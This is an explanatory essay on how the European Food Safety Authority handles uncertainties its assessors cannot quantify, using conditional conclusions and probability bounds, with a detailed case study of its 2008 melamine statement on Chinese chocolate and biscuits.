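# Conditional conclusions for uncertainties that risk assessors cannot quantify

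## How EFSA assessors arrive at a probability

A conditional conclusion is one that holds only if stated assumptions are true. Risk assessors use one when they know of a source of uncertainty but cannot say how likely it is to matter. In 2008, for instance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) examined the industrial chemical melamine in food. Its experts concluded that people in a high-exposure scenario would take in more than the tolerable daily amount. They said they did not know whether such a scenario occurred in Europe, and they gave it no probability, so their conclusion is conditional on the scenario.

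EFSA treats conditional conclusions as second best. It asks its experts to include as much of their uncertainty as they can in one overall probability, and to make assumptions only about what they cannot include.

### Who asks and who answers

EFSA is the European Union's agency for scientific advice on food safety and on animal and plant health. The European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state can ask it a question, and it can also take up questions on its own initiative. A working group of experts usually drafts the answer, and one of EFSA's standing scientific panels reviews and adopts it.

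EFSA's present rules on uncertainty come from its Scientific Committee, which develops methods for the whole agency. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) contains the instructions, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a longer supporting opinion, explains the reasoning. EFSA put a first draft out for public consultation in June 2015, began a trial of a revised draft with its panels in March 2016, and published the final text in January 2018 (EFSA, *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*). It announced that month that the guidance would apply to general scientific work from autumn 2018 and to regulated products, such as pesticides and food additives, later (EFSA, *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*).

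Under the rules, assessors must answer the scientific question and say how uncertain the answer is. Decision-makers, mostly officials of the Commission and the member states, act on the answer. They must also decide what to do about the uncertainty, because this means weighing the science against economics, law and social values. The supporting opinion also argues that every assessment must address uncertainty, because if the uncertainty of the answer made no difference to the person asking, that person could have guessed instead of asking EFSA.

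The Committee wants assessors to give decision-makers numbers because words do not convey uncertainty clearly enough. Suppose the estimated exposure is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20. A decision-maker needs to know how probable it is that the real exposure exceeds the real safe dose, and "low uncertainty" does not give that probability. Two experts can agree on the same phrase and mean different things by it. Words such as "negligible" also imply that the risk is acceptable, which is not for assessors to judge.

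### Bets and well-defined questions

EFSA asks for a subjective probability, which expresses how sure particular assessors are, given the evidence, time and resources they have. Benford and colleagues explain that a person can give a subjective probability for anything one could bet on, provided that it would be possible in principle to determine who had won. The final score of a match meets this condition, but whether it will be a "good game" does not, since the two sides may disagree afterwards about what they meant. To give the numbers a common meaning, an expert can compare the question with a coin or a die. Someone who is as sure of the answer as of heads on a fair coin has a probability of 50%. The statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage formally defined subjective probability, and it follows from their definition that the ordinary mathematics of probability applies to such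 judgements.

Frequentists apply probability only to uncertainty that comes from variability, such as chance differences between samples. They therefore cannot assign a probability to doubts about the quality of a data set, or about whether a result in rats applies to humans. Such doubts are often important in EFSA's work, which is the Committee's main reason for preferring the subjective view.

EFSA calls a question well-defined if an experiment or study could, in principle, settle it with certainty. The mean body weight of the EU population at a given moment is well-defined because it is clear what weighing everyone would measure, even though this will never be done. When a property cannot be observed so directly, such as whether a substance is genotoxic (damages genetic material), assessors can define it by the data and criteria that legislation or official guidance prescribes. When drafting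 a question, they check each word and replace terms like "high" or "safe" with something a study could check. They can also turn any conclusion expressed in words into a yes/no question by asking whether it is true.

EFSA holds that any well-defined question can have a probability, because a study that could settle the question could also settle a bet on it, and a person can state odds for that bet. Under this argument, the probability has a meaning but may still be a poor estimate, so EFSA has to rely on evidence and on the way it questions its experts to get a good one. The Committee accepts that without any relevant evidence, neither a probability nor a scientific conclusion is possible.

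Some social scientists and economists reject the whole approach. Following the economist Frank Knight, they reserve the word "uncertainty" for what nobody can quantify. The supporting opinion replies that Knight himself was willing to call it "subjective" probability, though this is a point about vocabulary more than substance. The Committee does concede, however, that assessors may be unable to quantify some source of uncertainty even when the question is well-defined. Their probability is then conditional on what they assume about that source.

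### Getting the number out of the experts

Experts tend to be overconfident, and in a group one forceful member can sway the rest. EFSA therefore uses expert knowledge elicitation, a structured and documented procedure for obtaining probability judgements. The organisers make sure the question is well defined, choose people with the right expertise and decide what form the answer should take. The experts review the evidence together, give their judgements under a protocol that counters the known biases, and explain their reasons. The record names the experts and reports their judgements without attributing them to individuals. If the experts still disagree, their disagreement counts as part of the uncertainty, and a compromise figure would hide it.

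A full elicitation takes a lot of time and money. For less important matters, Benford and colleagues allow a shorter, semi-formal version, or a judgement that the working group makes in an ordinary meeting. They advise using the quick methods to find out which uncertainties matter most and saving the formal ones for those.

Experts need not name an exact figure. They can give an approximate probability, such as "less than 5%", which means that they think their exact figure would fall within that range if they took the time to work it out. To help them, the Guidance offers a standard scale:

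| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |
| *More likely than not (wider option)* | *above 50%* |
| *Inconclusive, cannot conclude or unknown (wider option)* | *0–100%* |

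Experts choose a row of the scale by its probability range, not its verbal term, and must give the range whenever they report the term. They may combine neighbouring rows or use a range of their own. An expert who feels very unsure can start from the full 0–100% and rule out the rows that the evidence makes implausible. If the expert can't rule out any row, the conclusion should be reported as "inconclusive". The scale measures how sure the assessors are, not how common an effect is, so "unlikely (10–33%)" does not mean that 10–33% of consumers fall ill.

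The Committee adapted the scale from one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses. In the IPCC's version, "likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes "very likely", whereas EFSA's ranges do not overlap. The IPCC also advises quantifying uncertainty when the evidence is robust or the experts largely agree, but EFSA's Committee thinks that experts can give a subjective probability whatever the state of the evidence, as long as the question is well-defined. An expert with weak evidence can give a wider range.

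### Combining the uncertainties

In the quickest kind of analysis, assessors make one judgement about the combined effect of all the uncertainties they have identified. This is also the most approximate method, because people are poor at combining probabilities in their heads. For anything more demanding, the Committee recommends that assessors quantify the largest uncertainties separately, combine them by calculation, and leave the smaller ones until the end.

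The calculation can be very simple. Benford and colleagues give the example of intake, which is concentration multiplied by the amount eaten. Suppose experts judge that the concentration has a less than 10% probability of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and consumption a less than 5% probability of exceeding 0.2 kg a day. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of these values is exceeded. The probability of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%, however the two uncertainties depend on each other. This method is called probability bounds analysis.

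The first calculation almost always leaves out some uncertainties. The model may have the wrong structure, errors in two inputs may be correlated, and the assessors will have set aside some smaller matters earlier. They list these additional uncertainties next to the ones that the first probability already covers. For a doubt about the model, they ask how far its result might lie from the true value, rather than how probable it is that the model is correct, since no model is entirely correct.

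The assessors can then revise the first probability by judgement to account for the additional uncertainties. Or they can judge separately how much those uncertainties might change the result, and combine that judgement with the first probability by calculation.

Suppose a panel wants to know whether the average intake of a contaminant among EU adults exceeds 10 micrograms a day. From the uncertainties it has quantified so far, it calculates a median estimate of 5 micrograms and a 5% probability that the true average is above 10. But the food survey it used is old and left out home-grown vegetables.

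Suppose the experts agree that the 5% is too low and revise it by judgement to 7%. This revision may be too small because of what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number even when you know you should move away from it. The new probability would then leave out part of the additional uncertainty. To counter this, under the Guidance the group makes a first revision, discusses what might call for a larger one, revises again if necessary, and writes down the reasoning.

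Now suppose that the same experts put the 5% aside and ask only by what factor the true average might differ from the calculated one. They think it as likely to be higher as lower. They give a 5% probability that it is more than double the calculated figure and a 5% probability that it is less than half. To combine the two judgements, assume that both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and that they are independent. Each then has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.421, and together they have one of √(0.421² + 0.421²) = 0.596. The limit of 10 lies ln 2 = 0.693 above the median, or 1.16 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 12%. (In practice assessors would mostly let a computer do this by drawing many random values from each distribution and multiplying them, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.)

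On the scale, the experts have moved from "very unlikely (5–10%)" to "unlikely (10–33%)" without learning anything new about the contaminant. The 12% relies on the assumption of independence, which probability bounds analysis does not need. The average exceeds 10 only if the first estimate should have been above 7.07 or the factor is above 1.414, and each of these has a probability of about 20.5%. The probability that the average exceeds 10 is therefore at most 41%. This bound is valid under any dependence, but it is probably too loose to help anyone decide.

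The Committee considers calculation the more rigorous method if the assessors can specify a suitable model. After combining the two parts, the assessors still have to consider whether the model they used to combine them is in doubt, and if so, adjust the result by judgement. Calculation also helps little with yes/no questions. Benford and colleagues note that experts would probably decide first what the final probability should be and then work backwards to the adjustment that produces it. The main safeguard for such questions is the warning about anchoring.

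Each of these judgements is uncertain too. To avoid an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, the Committee has the experts make a judgement, consider how unsure they are of it, and widen the range until it also covers that doubt.

### Saying "safe" without a number

Decision-makers cannot always use a probability, because some EU legislation requires a plain positive or negative answer, for instance before a regulated product can go on the market. EFSA reconciles this requirement with its rules by using practical certainty, a probability close enough to 0% or 100% for decision-makers to treat the answer as certain. The level needed depends on the options open to decision-makers and what each would cost, so they must set the level or agree to it. If they cannot fix it in advance, assessors can report results for several levels and leave the choice until later.

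Suppose that, in the invented case, the Commission has agreed to accept 90% certainty. A panel that arrived at 7% by judgement is 93% sure that the average intake does not exceed the limit, and may say so without giving a probability. A panel that arrived at 12% by calculation is 88% sure, so it has to report its probability or state that it cannot conclude. Anchoring that shifts an estimate by a few percentage points can therefore change the answer the Commission receives.

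A panel may likewise use the word "safe" if it and the decision-makers share a definition of what the word refers to and how certain one must be before using it. The panel can then leave the probability out of the summary, but must still give the justification in the assessment or an annex.

In much of the work on regulated products, assessors follow a standard procedure instead of calculating a probability for each case. The procedure has allowances for uncertainty built in, such as a default factor of 100 to cover differences in sensitivity between species and between individuals, and decision-makers have already accepted it as a sufficient basis for their decisions. If the assessors check for uncertainties that the procedure does not cover and find none, they report the check and give the conclusion. Practical certainty then depends on how well the procedure was tested beforehand, and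 the Committee asks for that testing whenever EFSA develops or revises a standard procedure.

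## The rule for uncertainties that stay out of the probability

When experts cannot include a source of uncertainty in their probability, EFSA allows them to give a probability that covers the other sources, as long as they describe what they left out and state what they assumed about it.

Suppose a panel wants to know whether EU children's average intake of a mould toxin from breakfast cereal exceeds the tolerable amount. The panel combines all the uncertainties it can quantify and arrives at a probability of 5%. But some mills have started to dry their grain by a new method, and nobody has measured the toxin in that grain. The panel cannot say how probable it is that the method leaves more of the toxin than usual. It assumes that the method makes no difference, so the 5% is conditional on this assumption.

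### Why an uncertainty stays out

One of the two reasons Benford and colleagues give in the supporting opinion is that the assessors cannot make the question well-defined, even by redrafting it. The Committee doubts that such a question is suitable for scientific assessment.

The other reason applies to the toxin. Whether the new method leaves more of it is a clear question that a laboratory could answer, but these experts cannot make a quantitative judgement about it with the evidence they have today. Another panel might be able to, and so might the same panel next year. To find such cases, the Committee suggests that assessors try to quantify the combined effect of all the uncertainties they have identified. In doing so, they will see which ones they cannot include.

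Missing measurements alone do not justify leaving an uncertainty out of the probability. If the experts know how several similar drying methods affect the toxin, they can probably say something about the new one, for instance that it has a less than 10% probability of doubling the toxin content. They should then include that uncertainty in their probability, however roughly. Benford and colleagues expect assessors to be unable to quantify an uncertainty mostly when the problem is new or complex.

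### Silence is also an assumption

Suppose the panel had not mentioned the drying method. The toxin concentrations in its calculation all come from grain dried in the usual way, so the calculation treats all grain as if mills had dried it that way. The 5% would still depend on that assumption, but readers would not know it. Benford and colleagues warn in the Guidance that assessors who make no explicit assumption about an uncertainty make an implicit one, often that the uncertainty has no effect.

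The panel could assume that the new method doubles the toxin content, rather than that it has no effect, and report the probability for that scenario. It could also report on both scenarios. In the melamine case, EFSA's experts chose a high-exposure scenario.

A pessimistic scenario can sometimes remove the need for a condition. Suppose the experts know enough chemistry to be sure that the new method cannot more than double the toxin content, and they calculate a 20% probability that the intake exceeds the limit if the content doubles. They can then report a probability of "20% or less" without a condition. The uncertainty no longer counts as unquantified, because the experts have judged how large it could be.

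### What the assessors must write down

For each uncertainty that they leave out, assessors must record six things. In the toxin case, the record might look like this:

| What the assessors record | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the uncertainty arises | In the concentration of the toxin in cereal |
| Its cause | Some mills use a new drying method, and nobody has tested their grain |
| How it affects the result, but not how much | Drying can change the toxin content of grain, and therefore the intake |
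| Why they could not quantify it | They have no measurements and know of no comparable method |
| What they assumed | Grain dried by the new method contains as much toxin as other grain |
| What would reduce it or make it quantifiable | Tests on samples from the mills that use the method |

EFSA's online tutorial *Reporting uncertainty analysis* contains the same list. The last item is there so that decision-makers can consider whether to fund the research.

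The details can go in the body of the assessment, but the Guidance requires assessors to summarise the uncertainty and the assumption next to the probability. Its later instructions for the executive summary mention only a brief description of the unquantified sources. A panel that followed those alone could write "5%" and add that new drying methods are a source of uncertainty, without disclosing that it had assumed they have no effect. A reader might then think the 5% already allowed for the new methods.

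EFSA's press officers have clearer instructions. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) tells them to state any conditions or assumptions behind a conclusion. Its example is an assessment that assumes consumers follow dietary advice fully and would change if they followed it only in part. However, only about a tenth of the more than 500 assessments and reports EFSA publishes each year come with a news story or similar material. In the rest, the assessors have to make any conditions clear themselves.

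### Why assessors may not call it "negligible"

As long as an uncertainty stays outside the probability, assessors may not describe it as negligible, minor, large, likely or unlikely. Benford and colleagues reason that by leaving an uncertainty out, assessors imply that they cannot say even approximately how much it might change the conclusion. Assessors who call it minor have made an approximate judgement of its effect, so they should go back and include it in their probability, at least approximately.

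This argument is sound for words that express probability. An expert who thinks it unlikely that the new method adds toxin would surely rule out a probability of 90%, and anyone who can rule out part of the scale can give an approximate probability. The expert may not know whether "unlikely" means 10% or 30% in this case, but can give a range that includes both.

It is less clear what assessors may say about the direction of an uncertainty's effect. They have to record how an uncertainty affects the result, and "it can only raise the intake" seems to be an acceptable entry. But if the new method can only add toxin, the probability of exceeding the limit is at least the 5% that the panel calculated assuming no effect, so the panel could report "at least 5%" without a condition. Hart and colleagues put words about direction in the same category as words about magnitude, and note that the Guidance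 discourages both unless assessors define them quantitatively.

A panel can also comply with the ban by deleting the word. If the experts believe that the effect of the drying is minor, and they delete that judgement from the report without changing their probability, the decision-maker learns less than before. A reviewer would have to ask the experts whether they really have no view.

### Conditions that apply to every assessment

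All assessments are conditional to some extent. They depend on the current state of science, on how much of it the experts could examine in the time they had, and on the experts' own judgement. They also assume that there are no unknown unknowns, meaning relevant uncertainties that nobody on the panel has thought of. Benford and colleagues call this general conditionality. Assessors need not mention it in each report, because decision-makers can allow for it themselves. For example, they might be more careful with a new technology than with a subject that scientists have studied for decades, or give the experts more time when a lot depends on the answer.

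The condition about drying is specific to one assessment. Officials cannot guess which known uncertainties a panel left out of its probability, or what it assumed about them, so the panel has to state both.

Whether a condition is general or specific depends on what the panel has noticed. If none of the experts had heard of the new drying method, it would have been an unknown unknown, and they would have published their 5% without a specific condition. A careless panel can therefore publish a conclusion with fewer specific conditions. The main protection against this is EFSA's requirement that assessors systematically check each part of their assessment for sources of uncertainty.

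Assessors also leave some known uncertainties off the list because the decision-makers have already accepted them. If the Commission has agreed that an assessment of certain member states is a good enough basis for an EU-wide decision, the panel does not have to analyse how well those states represent the others.

### From a conditional probability to an unconditional one

A decision-maker wants to know how probable it is that children exceed the limit, whether or not the panel's assumption is true. Call the assumption A and the event that the average intake exceeds the limit H. The panel has given P(H|A), the probability of H if A is true. Write p for this number. The law of total probability connects it with P(H), the probability that the decision-maker wants:

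P(H) = p × P(A) + P(H|not A) × (1 − P(A))

The panel has not said what happens if A is false, so P(H|not A) could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, P(H) has its lowest possible value, p × P(A). If it is 1, P(H) has its highest possible value, p × P(A) + 1 − P(A).

Now suppose that P(A) is at least a. The lowest value is smallest, and the highest value is largest, when P(A) is exactly a. Therefore

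ap ≤ P(H) ≤ ap + 1 − a

For the panel's 5%, this gives:

| Probability that A is true | Probability that the intake exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | 4.95% to 5.95% |
| At least 95% | 4.75% to 9.75% |
| At least 90% | 4.5% to 14.5% |
| At least 50% | 2.5% to 52.5% |
| Unknown | 0% to 100% |

The width of the range is 1 − a, so it depends only on how sure the decision-maker can be of the assumption. Better data on anything else will not narrow it. If the panel used a new food survey and its estimate fell from 5% to 1%, a decision-maker who was at least 90% sure of A would have a range of 0.9% to 10.9%, which is as wide as before.

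The range widens quickly as assumptions are added. Suppose the 5% depends on three assumptions, each with a probability of at least 95%. The probability that at least one is false is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, so the probability that all three are true is at least 85%. P(H) then lies between 4.25% and 19.25%.

If nobody can say anything about A, the 5% does not limit P(H) at all. Officials still learn from it that they would have little reason to worry if the new drying method made no difference, so the drying method is what they need to investigate.

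### Conditional or inconclusive

On EFSA's scale, a probability of 0–100% means "inconclusive". So if a panel can say nothing about its assumption, or about what would happen if the assumption were false, its answer to the original question is inconclusive. It then has to decide whether to offer the conditional conclusion as advice anyway. Benford and colleagues tell assessors to consider whether this is justified, but give no criterion.

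A conditional conclusion seems most useful when decision-makers can check the assumption or make it true. Benford and colleagues point out that some unquantified uncertainties concern things that decision-makers can influence, such as how many people adopt a practice and whether the authorities enforce it. If the toxin panel had assumed that mills clean their dryers as the law requires, officials could order inspections. When decision-makers can neither check the assumption nor affect it, "inconclusive" is the better report, because the conditional figure is of little use and people may quote the 5% and forget the condition.

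Where the law requires a yes or no, a panel needs practical certainty, which it cannot have if the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. It must then report that it cannot conclude, unless the decision-makers agree to make the assumption part of the question. For example, they could ask only about cereal from grain that mills have dried in the usual way. The 5% would then be an unconditional answer to a narrower question, and the new method would need a separate assessment.

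Hart and colleagues require assessors to describe the uncertainties behind an inconclusive assessment, so that readers at least learn why there is no answer. The papers they selected for their review contained no examples of inconclusive assessments, so the review offers no evidence on whether officials understand a conditional conclusion better or worse than an inconclusive one.

### Stirling's objection

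Benford and colleagues also respond to Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy who shares Knight's view that uncertainty is by definition unquantifiable. They say he also objects that nobody can give a probability without first listing all the possibilities. Stirling distinguishes four conditions. Under "risk", people understand both the possibilities and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty" they lack the probabilities, under "ambiguity" they cannot agree on or define the possibilities, and under "ignorance" they lack both. He recommends different methods for each condition, some of which involve stakeholders and their values as well as scientists.

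The Committee replies that a subjective probability does not require a complete list. To bet on whether the toxin intake exceeds the limit, an expert only needs to know what would count as exceeding it. However, Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the probability of "some other answer" when nobody has specified the other answers.

They also argue that Stirling's conditions apply to single sources of uncertainty, and that most assessments contain a mixture. The toxin panel may have good data on how much cereal children eat and know nothing about the new drying method. Declaring the whole question unquantifiable would waste the cereal data. EFSA's remit is limited to science, so once it has listed what its experts could not quantify, others can decide whether to consult stakeholders as well.

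The reply about lists is convincing, but the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. EFSA allows for unquantified uncertainties, so it accepts that Stirling's "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" exist but disagrees about how common they are. It leaves out of the probability only what its experts have tried and failed to quantify, whereas a Knightian would leave out anything without a solid basis for a probability. A Knightian could also say that a 5% based on a hunch looks the same in a report as a 5% based on good data. EFSA answers that experts with weak evidence should give a wider range, so the strength of its answer depends largely on whether they do.

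### Whether "we can say nothing" is a probability

Some theorists think that assessors can always quantify their uncertainty about a well-defined question. They use imprecise probability, which describes a person's uncertainty by a lower and an upper bound. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin, in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, explain the bounds in terms of bets. The lower bound for A is the most that a person would pay for a bet that returns one euro if A is true. The upper bound is 1 minus the most that the person would pay for a bet that returns one euro if A is false. Someone who can say nothing about A would pay nothing for either bet, which gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. "We can say nothing" is then a probability judgement like any other, and putting it into the formula for P(H) gives 0% to 100%.

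Experts are rarely so ignorant. Raices Cruz and colleagues describe another way to give probabilities a meaning, from the statistician Dennis Lindley, in which a probability of 20% means being as sure of something as of drawing a red ball from an urn where two of the ten balls are red. The risk researcher Terje Aven recommends this comparison over betting in *Further reflections on EFSA's work on uncertainty in scientific assessments* (2021), because the price someone will pay for a bet also depends on how much they value the prize. In these terms, an expert with nothing at all to say about the drying method could not even say that "it makes no difference" is more probable than drawing the only red ball from an urn of a million balls.

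An expert in that position could not learn from evidence either. Suppose a laboratory result is 100 times more probable if A is true than if A is false. By Bayes's rule, the result multiplies the odds of A by 100. An expert who started with a range of 1% to 99% for A would now have a range of about 50% to 99.99%. But an expert who started with 0% to 100% would still have 0% to 100%, because that range includes probabilities so close to zero that they stay close to zero even when their odds are multiplied by 100. Yet EFSA asks assessors to name research that would reduce each unquantified uncertainty or make it quantifiable, so it must expect them to learn from the results.

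Experts who leave an uncertainty out therefore probably know a little about it, and under a strict reading of the rule they should include it, even though this can make their report look worse. If the toxin panel can say only that A has a probability of at least 1%, its probability that the intake exceeds the limit is anywhere from 0.05% to 99.05%. A panel that claims to know nothing about A can publish a probability of 5% conditional on A, which looks far more informative. Panels therefore have a reason to exaggerate their ignorance. They could avoid this problem by reporting both the range and the conditional figure, which the Guidance does not forbid.

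A range can still be useful when ignorance is less extreme. Raices Cruz and colleagues analysed how much aluminium children take in each week from chocolate and cocoa products. They first used a single probability distribution for each uncertain input, and found a 98% probability that fewer than 5 in 10,000 children exceed the safe level. They then replaced some of these distributions with sets of distributions, updated every distribution in each set with the same data, and looked for the most extreme results. This gave a probability of at least 98% that fewer than 120 in 10,000 children exceed the level. They chose the sets to illustrate the method, so the figures are not a finding about chocolate. But a panel could use the same method for an uncertainty it would otherwise leave out. Raices Cruz and colleagues propose it to EFSA because the Guidance does not explain how to update an approximate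 probability when new data arrive.

They also mention that Aven and others want assessors to report how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. This would be hard to reconcile with EFSA's ban on magnitude words. A panel that called its assumption about drying "well supported" would imply that the assumption is probably true, so EFSA's rule would require the panel to give at least an approximate probability.

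### Who judges what the experts could not

When officials receive a conditional 5%, they can ignore the drying method, pay for research or take precautions. Each choice involves judging how much the drying matters. Benford and colleagues admit in the supporting opinion that assessors would generally make this judgement better when the uncertainty is scientific, and they use this as a further argument for including as much as possible in the probability. But for any uncertainty still outside the probability, the rule leaves a scientific judgement to officials because the scientists felt unable to make it.

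In *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty*, Sahlin and Troffaes defended a 2016 draft of the Guidance against critics who feared that openness about uncertainty would reduce public trust in EFSA. They argue that assessors should not withhold known uncertainties from decision-makers to protect trust, and that openness can also increase trust. On unquantified uncertainties, they note only that assessors should identify and describe them. Their argument is a good reason to tell officials about the drying method, but it does not help officials judge it. EFSA has since held a training workshop for risk managers, partly to help them interpret and use what EFSA tells them about certainty (Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus, 2022, *Degree of certainty in scientific advice*).

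Without judging the assumption themselves, assessors could help officials more by calculating how probable it must be to support a decision. Suppose the Commission will take no action if it can be at least 90% sure that the average intake is within the limit. The highest possible value of P(H) must then be no more than 10%. With p at 5%, this requires a to be at least 0.90 / 0.95, or about 94.7%. So if officials take no action based on the panel's 5%, and know nothing about what would happen if the assumption were false, they are in effect treating the assumption as at least about 95% certain.

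The panel can work out this figure from its own 5% and the certainty that the Commission wants. EFSA does not require the panel to do this, but officials could then ask specifically whether anyone is 95% sure that the new drying method makes no difference. Experts who could not quantify the uncertainty about the drying method might still be able to answer that.

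## The 2008 melamine statement, a conclusion tied to a scenario

EFSA's experts had only five days to write the melamine statement, which came out ten years before the Guidance. They did not know whether any contaminated chocolate or biscuits were on sale in Europe, so they calculated how much melamine children would take in if they were.

### The request

In September 2008 it emerged that infant formula containing melamine, a chemical used to make plastics and glues, was giving Chinese babies kidney stones. People at milk-collecting stations had watered down raw milk and added melamine to hide the dilution. This worked because melamine is rich in nitrogen, which common protein tests measure. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account by World Health Organization (WHO) staff, reports that about 300,000 infants and young children suffered kidney or urinary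 tract problems and six died.

The EU did not allow imports of Chinese milk, but Chinese chocolate and biscuits could have reached it and might have contained contaminated milk powder. Agence Europe (2008) reported that on Friday 19 September the European Commission said it did not think European consumers were at risk, but asked member states to check more Chinese goods at the border. The same day, the Commission asked EFSA for urgent advice about the chocolate and biscuits. It wanted to know the worst exposure a European consumer might have, and noted that it had no evidence of any contaminated imports. EFSA dated its answer 24 September and announced it the next day.

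### The calculation for chocolate

EFSA compared the exposure with the tolerable daily intake (TDI), an estimate of how much of a substance a person can consume every day over a lifetime without an appreciable risk to health. Toxicologists often derive a TDI by taking a dose that did no visible harm to animals and dividing it by a safety factor. In 2007, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration took a dose of 63 mg of melamine per kg of body weight a day, which had caused no stones in a 13-week rat study, and divided it by 100 to get a TDI of 0.63 mg/kg. EFSA had no time to review the toxicity studies, so it adopted a TDI of 0.5 mg/kg that an earlier EU committee had set in the 1980s.

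For a child who eats a lot of chocolate, EFSA used these figures, which Benford and colleagues reproduce in an annex to their supporting opinion:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine in the milk powder | 2,563 mg/kg | Highest level reported in Chinese infant formula, as there were no data for milk powder |
| Milk powder in the chocolate | 25% | Top of the usual range of 15–25% |
| Chocolate eaten | 0.042 kg a day | EU average of 0.014 kg, scaled up to an amount that about 5% of people exceed |
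| Body weight | 20 kg | Default value for a child |

The chocolate would contain 2,563 × 0.25 = 641 mg of melamine per kg. A child who ate 0.042 kg of it would take in 26.9 mg, or about 1.35 mg per kg of body weight, which is 269% of the TDI of 0.5 mg per kg.

A child who ate the average amount of the same chocolate would reach 90% of the TDI. EFSA (2008) therefore concluded that children who ate average amounts would not exceed the TDI, but that in the worst case, children who ate a lot of chocolate, milk toffee or biscuits would. Those who ate both biscuits and chocolate "could potentially exceed the TDI by more than threefold". EFSA said it was "presently unknown" whether such high exposure occurred in Europe.

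The result for chocolate depends heavily on the first number in the table. EFSA had data on 491 batches of infant formula from 109 companies, and 69 of these batches, from 22 companies, contained melamine. The 2,563 mg/kg came from one company, Sanlu. The highest level at any other company was 619 mg/kg, which would put the child at 65% of the TDI. The median of the companies' highest levels was 29 mg/kg, which would put the child at 3%. The child would exceed the TDI from chocolate alone only if the powder in it contained more than about 950 mg/kg. So the scenario requires powder about as contaminated as Sanlu's to have ended up in chocolate sold in Europe, and a child to have eaten three times the average amount of that chocolate every day.

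### The condition EFSA stated

Benford and colleagues use the statement as their example of an assessment that makes its condition explicit. EFSA's experts reported the exposure in their scenario and said immediately afterwards that they did not know whether the scenario occurred. They also avoided calling it "unlikely", as the 2018 rules would later require. The Commission could therefore see that the figure depended on the scenario, and that it would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the scenario was real.

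The experts may have known a little more than "presently unknown" suggests. They warned that their calculation for one kind of filled biscuit might be a gross overestimate, because they had no indication that China exported such biscuits to Europe. They considered the chocolate scenario more realistic. Under the 2018 rules, a reviewer could have asked them to express this comparison as at least a rough probability.

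EFSA treated adults differently. Its highest estimate for adults was 120% of the TDI, for someone who ate an average amount of biscuits and a lot of chocolate, yet it concluded that the exposure did not raise concerns. Benford and colleagues infer that the experts had considered how probable this scenario was and how cautious their assumptions were, and had judged harm improbable enough to reach that conclusion. They note that giving the probability would have been more transparent. Both conclusions assume that the same contaminated powder reached Europe, but EFSA told readers this was unknown only when discussing children.

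### The conditions it left unstated

The 269% also depends on the TDI. EFSA said which TDI it was using and noted that it was meant for lifetime exposure, whereas people might eat the contaminated food only briefly. But EFSA gave no details of the study behind the TDI. Benford and colleagues later listed the uncertainties in the statement and noted that EFSA had assumed that the study was adequate and that the earlier committee had applied the usual safety factor of 100.

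In 2010 EFSA cut the TDI to 0.2 mg/kg because a new statistical analysis indicated that melamine might damage the kidneys at lower intakes than experts had thought. The WHO's experts had already reached the same figure in 2008, by a method that Gossner and colleagues describe. The experts modelled how the number of male rats with bladder stones rose with the dose, and estimated the dose that would cause stones in 10% of the rats. They took the lower end of that estimate's uncertainty range, 35 mg/kg a day, and divided it by 200 instead of 100. The extra factor of two allowed for the sensitivity of infants and for stones that the laboratories might have missed, since melamine crystals dissolve in the formalin used to preserve tissue. The result, 0.175, rounds to 0.2.

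With the new TDI, the exposure of the child who eats a lot of chocolate is 673% of the TDI instead of 269%, although the child takes in the same amount of melamine. The revision matters even more for the reassuring conclusions. The exposure of the child who eats an average amount rises from 90% to 224% of the TDI, so EFSA could no longer have said that such children would stay within it. The highest estimate for an adult rises from 120% to 300%. The error in the TDI would have done no harm if officials had found out in 2008 that no contaminated chocolate was reaching Europe, but it would have led them to worry about too few people if they had found out that some was.

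EFSA's worst case for contamination was also too low. Gossner and colleagues describe a later study of 40 samples of Sanlu powder from children's homes, which found melamine levels of up to 4,700 mg/kg. Using the highest level in the chocolate calculation would give 493% of the old TDI. Almost three quarters of the samples also contained cyanuric acid, a related chemical. In animals, the two chemicals together cause much worse kidney damage than either does alone. Benford and colleagues do not include cyanuric acid in their list of the statement's uncertainties. It may not have mattered much, because the samples contained very little of it, with a median of 1.2 mg/kg.

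Other assumptions probably made the risk look larger than it was. EFSA compared exposure that may have lasted only a few weeks with a TDI meant for lifetime exposure, and it assumed that every piece of chocolate the child ate was made with the most contaminated powder on record.

### Other answers to nearly the same question

To demonstrate different methods of uncertainty analysis, Benford and colleagues reworked the chocolate calculation in their annex. They asked whether the worst-case exposure of high-consuming European children, from chocolate containing contaminated Chinese milk powder, exceeds the safe level, and by how much. They compared every result with the old TDI of 0.5:

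| Method | Worst-case exposure |
|---|---|
| EFSA's calculation from 2008 | 2.7 times the TDI |
| Expert judgement of how far the inputs could be wrong | Less than 0.3 to 13 times |
| Interval analysis, using the lowest and highest possible value of each input | 11 to 66 times |
| Probability bounds analysis | At most a 10% probability of more than 37 times |
| Monte Carlo simulation | A 95% probability of 14 to 30 times |

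Benford and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not a new assessment of melamine. They attribute the apparent conflicts to different assumptions and warn against using them to judge the methods.

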